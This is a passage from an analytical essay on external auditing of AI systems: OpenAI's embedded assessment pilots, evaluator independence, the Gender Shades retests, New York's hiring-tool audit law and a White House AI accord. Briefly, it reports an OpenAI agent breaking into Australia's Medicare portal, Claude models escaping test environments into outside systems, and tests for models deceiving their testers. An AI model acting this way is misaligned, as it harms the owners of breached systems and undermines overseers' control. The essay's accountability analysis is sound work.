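
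The fourth organisation is Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The work lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

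Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about the terms.

The bar on publishing findings about internal models is the most serious restriction, because the main reason to embed auditors is to examine what happens before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it can report this to the committee but not to the public. The committee is what Bovens calls a forum, since it can question OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company.

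Critics have focused on auditors' access to people. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked.

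Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it included some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the pilot, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

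The assessors have not yet reported. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. An inconclusive report would still be useful if the assessors explained what missing access prevented them from reaching a conclusion.

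### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An auditor who depends on fees from the companies she audits has a reason to please them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that financial auditing suffered from this kind of rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. Fixing the fee in advance, whatever the result, solves only part of the problem, because she may still want next year's contract. Insurers, who lose money if an audit understates a risk, could pay instead, or the money could come from a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry. The paper doesn't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

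Other industries often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI, because an auditor that earned all its income equally from five leading laboratories would get 20% from each.

Even unpaid evaluators may hesitate to offend a company, because they need it to give them access. Transluce, for example, hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the details depend on OpenAI.

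OpenAI has good reason to screen auditors who will work close to its most valuable secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Independent auditors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models, and many experts hold shares in the companies they might examine. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

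Publication terms vary widely. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't know what the post would have contained if approval hadn't been required. Transluce's terms are better because OpenAI can request redactions but can't veto Transluce's conclusions about released models.

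Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is easier to defend when the finding is a working jailbreak, which would help attackers if it were published before the fix. There is less reason to hold back a finding that a company ignored its own release rules, because attackers couldn't use it.

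Evaluators have begun to standardise these terms. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard includes requirements on independence, specifies that payment should not depend on the results, and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

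AEF-1 should make evaluations easier to compare, and make it harder for a company to describe a three-day test as an independent audit. But evaluators wrote the standard, and disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a public board oversees accountants in the United States.

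Evaluators also have an interest in this debate. Deeper outside evaluation would bring them more work and influence, just as resisting it would let companies avoid scrutiny. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote Casper's paper, and staff from Apollo and METR helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Three dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how difficult contact between employees and evaluators can be. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

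The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, all three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts are not enough to determine who is right. An employee can have a sound safety concern and still break a legitimate confidentiality rule while pursuing it, and a company can use such a rule to punish someone for being inconvenient. The effect on other employees matters to an auditor whichever account is correct. Someone who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to mention a problem to METR, even if OpenAI would not have objected.

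Under the November terms, OpenAI has to be involved in the unplanned conversations most likely to surprise it. Written rules would help. Before an assessment starts, the company could list what employees may tell assessors without asking anyone, and name a person to decide doubtful cases quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, which could let an employee reach the auditor without going through a manager.

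### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A thief with a model's weights could run it without filters, and competitors would like to know how it was trained. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Six assessors would increase the number of people with access by 0.6% if 1,000 employees already have it, but by 30% if only 20 do. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be a smaller risk than employees in one respect, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who take their know-how with them.

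Other industries protect confidential information by controlling how auditors work. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies considering a merger let a small separate team read confidential files in a closed environment. An AI company can likewise let auditors use the weights on its own machines without letting them make copies. Sharing a small part of the weights is probably harmless, but the company has to choose the permitted calculations carefully because some combinations of weights and activations that seem safe would let someone reconstruct the rest of the weights.

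Technical protection for both sides is less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the company, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Hiding the test also matters, because a company that can watch an auditor's questions can prepare for them next time.

Security is a good reason to control where auditors work and what they take away, but a much weaker reason to stop them from examining a risk at all or to hide their overall conclusion from the public. For example, OpenAI may need to keep the name and abilities of an unreleased model secret, but an assessor could still report finding a serious problem in an unreleased model without giving details that would help a competitor.

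Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that might suit the delivery company's auditor. The laboratory gives her full access to a mock version of the model, which she uses to develop her tests. The laboratory then runs those tests on the real weights and returns the results. She would never hold the real weights, but she would have to trust the laboratory to run her tests on the model that the hiring tool uses. She could partly check this by having the laboratory run a set of prompts on the model it tested and comparing the answers with those the model gives through the vendor's account.

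## Who has to answer when a weakness is found?

Suppose the delivery company's auditor confirms that women reach the shortlist at only 0.75 times the rate of men. Applicants won't benefit until somebody acts on that finding. The auditor must tell the people who can act, they must be obliged to reply, and the vendor must repair the tool. Then someone must test it again, and the organisation responsible must face a consequence if it did nothing. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, only about a third of findings complete all five (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 33%). The public record suggests that many findings stop at the second step, because few rules oblige a company to reply.

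### Face classifiers before and after an audit

One well-documented finding was followed by a retest. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, used pictures of members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% darker-skinned. The products were right about 99% of the time on lighter-skinned men, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*, but IBM's was wrong on about 35% of darker-skinned women.

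The auditors sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in the text. The results became public, with names, on 9 February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
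|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Naming competitors together probably helped, since none would want to be the only one that hadn't improved. But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

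IBM had also run its own replica of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% in the retest. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Its figure would have misled a customer whose application used every answer, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the retest.

The repairs did not extend much beyond the task the auditors had tested. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. By then Amazon had also faced a public audit, in Raji and Buolamwini's 2018 retest. When the products guessed sex, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit. When they estimated age, the gap was about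 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Each group had only 20 people, so these figures are rough, but both companies had a much larger gap for age than for sex.

The pressure on these companies came from publicity and competition, since no law required them to answer the auditors. In 2020, after protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon paused sales to the police for at least a year. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the protests.

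### A breach that Australia heard about in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The delay was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September), more than four times the European Union's normal limit for reporting serious incidents.

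The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable. For at least two months, the people running the portal could not look for the weakness the agent had used, check whether anyone else had used it, or warn patients if necessary. Delay can also destroy evidence. If a portal deletes its access logs after 60 days, a government told on day 63 has to rely on the company's account of what its agent read.

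The Australian government could not have protected itself through a contract, because the agent was not authorised to be in the portal. Other organisations are in the same position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation. Only a law can give such organisations a right to be notified promptly.

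A reporting deadline normally runs from the day the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. When METR's researchers began testing OpenAI's monitoring, for example, it did not cover reinforcement learning runs. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by counting the deadline from the day a company with adequate monitoring would have noticed the incident.

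### Legal protection for people who report flaws

An outsider who looks for flaws takes legal risks that a company's own testers don't. To find out whether a job site ranks women lower than men, a researcher may have to submit fake CVs, which can break the site's terms of use. In the United States, she also has to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced the risk by using each product as an ordinary software developer would. That approach works for software that anyone can buy, but not for a tool that applicants can reach only through an employer's application form.

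In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy helps someone who reports the white-letter trick, but it may not help someone who studies bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account.

*Gender Shades* borrowed a procedure from computer security called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a set period to respond, and then publishes. Here the period was 52 days. Without a fixed publication date, a company could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. A law could protect researchers who follow this procedure, do no damage and leave private data alone. The law would need to set a longer period before publication for working jailbreaks.

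### What companies did about 179 findings

A developer may say nothing even after a finding is public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the best count so far of how often this happens. Stephen Casper, its first author, and his team collected 449 reports on leading models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

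Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The team classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a public response to each. A response counted if the company documented a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%).

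The 154 findings (86%) counted as having no response may include flaws that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without mentioning who had found them. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share of findings that led to a repair would be 57%. But outsiders would not know which half, and a client who wanted to find out would have to repeat the tests.

Companies have some reason to keep quiet about flaws, because admitting one can attract lawsuits and attackers. But they can often describe a remedy without explaining how to exploit the flaw. OpenAI did so when it announced that its monitoring now covered the reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models, a claim that another evaluator can check.

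Governments did little more with the findings. The team documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal rules for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. A simple version might give a developer 30 days to state publicly whether it accepts a finding, what it will change and when someone can retest the model. The developer could reject the finding but would have to give reasons that other experts could examine.

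### New York's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. An employer that breaks the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

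*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). The study could not establish that any employer had broken the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this description. If the delivery company says that its ranking is one factor among several, an outsider can't see that the recruiter reads only the top twenty names. The study calls this "null compliance" because a missing audit report doesn't show whether the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply to it.

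Nearly all the published audits reported a ratio above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but that may be because employers with bad results kept them private. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half of their tools score below 0.8. If 17 of the 20 employers with good results publish them and only one of the others does, 17 of the 18 published audits are favourable. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, since a published ratio of 0.75 could support a discrimination claim. A lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine for one violation, which is $547,500 a year at $1,500 a day.

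Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer that published a ratio of 0.5 and kept using the tool would comply with this law, though it might be breaking others. The rules also leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that she can examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit might therefore leave out the recruiter's top-twenty habit.

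### Complaints that never arrived

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The state comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

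The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department had even more trouble with employers that had disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Office of the New York State Comptroller, *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025).

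*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt write that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely tried it. The department blamed a lack of resources, which fits Timko and Schmidt's reading better. It also replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations, which is a weak defence because the department had made it so hard to complain.

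The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to commit to investigating all the potential violations. It has since become tougher generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. Levine's staff may find more violations, but they will need information from inside companies to learn which employers the law covers.

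### The employer, the vendor and the laboratory

Local Law 144 regulates employers, although most of them lease their tools. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a software company elsewhere. Suppose the delivery company publishes the ratio of 0.75. It can't retrain the model, and neither it nor its auditor can usually see the training data. The vendor can change the scoring instructions, but the law does not require it to. If the fault is in the language model, the vendor has to ask the laboratory for help.

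A sensible division would make each organisation responsible for the weaknesses it can fix. The laboratory would answer for the model, the vendor for the instructions and the text extractor, and the delivery company for a recruiter who stops reading after twenty names. The EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer in roughly this way, though most of its high-risk rules don't apply yet.

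This division does little to help a rejected applicant, who doesn't know which part failed and may never have heard of the vendor. The law could let her bring her claim against the delivery company alone and let the company recover the money from whoever caused the fault. This resembles one of Bovens's answers to the problem of many hands, in which any member of an organisation can answer for the whole. Such a rule would also give employers a reason to demand better contracts. But a small employer has little bargaining power over a large laboratory and might have to pay for faults it couldn't see or repair.

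The vendor's other clients also need to hear about the finding, since they lease the same tool. Local Law 144 requires each of them to commission or obtain an audit, but nobody has to send them this finding. A contract requiring the vendor to pass findings on to all its clients would be an easy improvement.

### A promise to hire auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six leading American AI developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI.

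According to Mascellino, the accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess these controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

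The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply.

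On paper, the accord covers repair better than Local Law 144 does, because both the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure problems get fixed. Its weakness is that it creates no legal requirements and attaches no penalty to a missed deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the board, which is a forum in Bovens's sense, but none of the four layers includes a duty to inform the public or the people harmed by a model. OpenAI's embedded assessments show how much the value of such an arrangement depends on its terms.

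Congress is considering stronger measures, though none of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

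### Do audits protect the companies?

Some critics think audits can make accountability worse by giving companies a reputation for safety they haven't earned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. *Saving Face* notes that several American bills would have used results from audits of face classifiers, such as *Gender Shades*, as a condition for accrediting the technology. On the October 2019 figures, Microsoft and Amazon might have earned a fairness certificate even though their age estimates were far less accurate for darker-skinned women.

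An auditor can also meet a standard of independence without being independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the standard that several evaluation organisations wrote for themselves, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while assessing a company that had just offered her a job at four times her salary. Donors to evaluation organisations can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also does not address an evaluator's fear of losing access after a harsh report.

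Bak-Coleman concludes that the industry has captured these evaluations. His examples show that a biased evaluator could meet the standard, but not that any particular evaluation was biased, and METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring was unflattering. Still, readers also need to be able to trust favourable reports, and a standard with these gaps gives them little help.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes a more basic objection about the burden of proof. It argues that companies should have to show that a system is safe, but evaluation organisations let them carry on until someone shows that it is dangerous. It also points out that AISI itself does not regard its evaluations as comprehensive assessments of safety. A law could reverse the burden, as the FDA's rules do for many medical devices. A regulator would then need evidence of safety, much of which would come from the same imperfect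 tests. If the evidence was inconclusive, however, the developer would have to wait instead of carrying on.

Defenders of auditing reply that better rules can prevent false assurance. Tighter standards would address some of Bak-Coleman's complaints, for example by barring people from auditing a company if they have worked for it in the past two years or are discussing a job there. But evaluators would still fear losing access as long as companies decide whom to admit. To remove that fear, evaluators would need a legal right of access, or a regulator would have to assign them.

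Public reports help if they state which version the auditor examined, what the auditor could not see and which findings have not been fixed. A reader of such a report on Microsoft's classifier would have known that the audit covered sex but not age. New York's experience suggests that a central register is also needed, so that people can notice when a report is missing. The city has no register and relies on employers to post their own reports.

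Auditors could also be held liable for careless work. Suppose an auditor can save $100,000 by skipping some checks, with a 5% chance that a fault she missed will be discovered and a court will blame her. On average, she still saves money unless she would have to pay more than $2 million in damages. Liability could deter carelessness, but courts need accepted standards to decide what a careful auditor would have done, and AI auditing has few. It might also lead some auditors to refuse difficult clients, when auditors are already scarce, or to write reports too vague to be wrong.

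It also matters whether the auditor's liability adds to the developer's or replaces it. If a clean audit gave a hiring vendor immunity from discrimination claims, the vendor would look for the least demanding auditor. If the vendor stayed liable, it would have a reason to choose an auditor who would find faults before an applicant's lawyer does. In court, the audit should then count as evidence of what the vendor knew, including any weakness it read about and did not fix.
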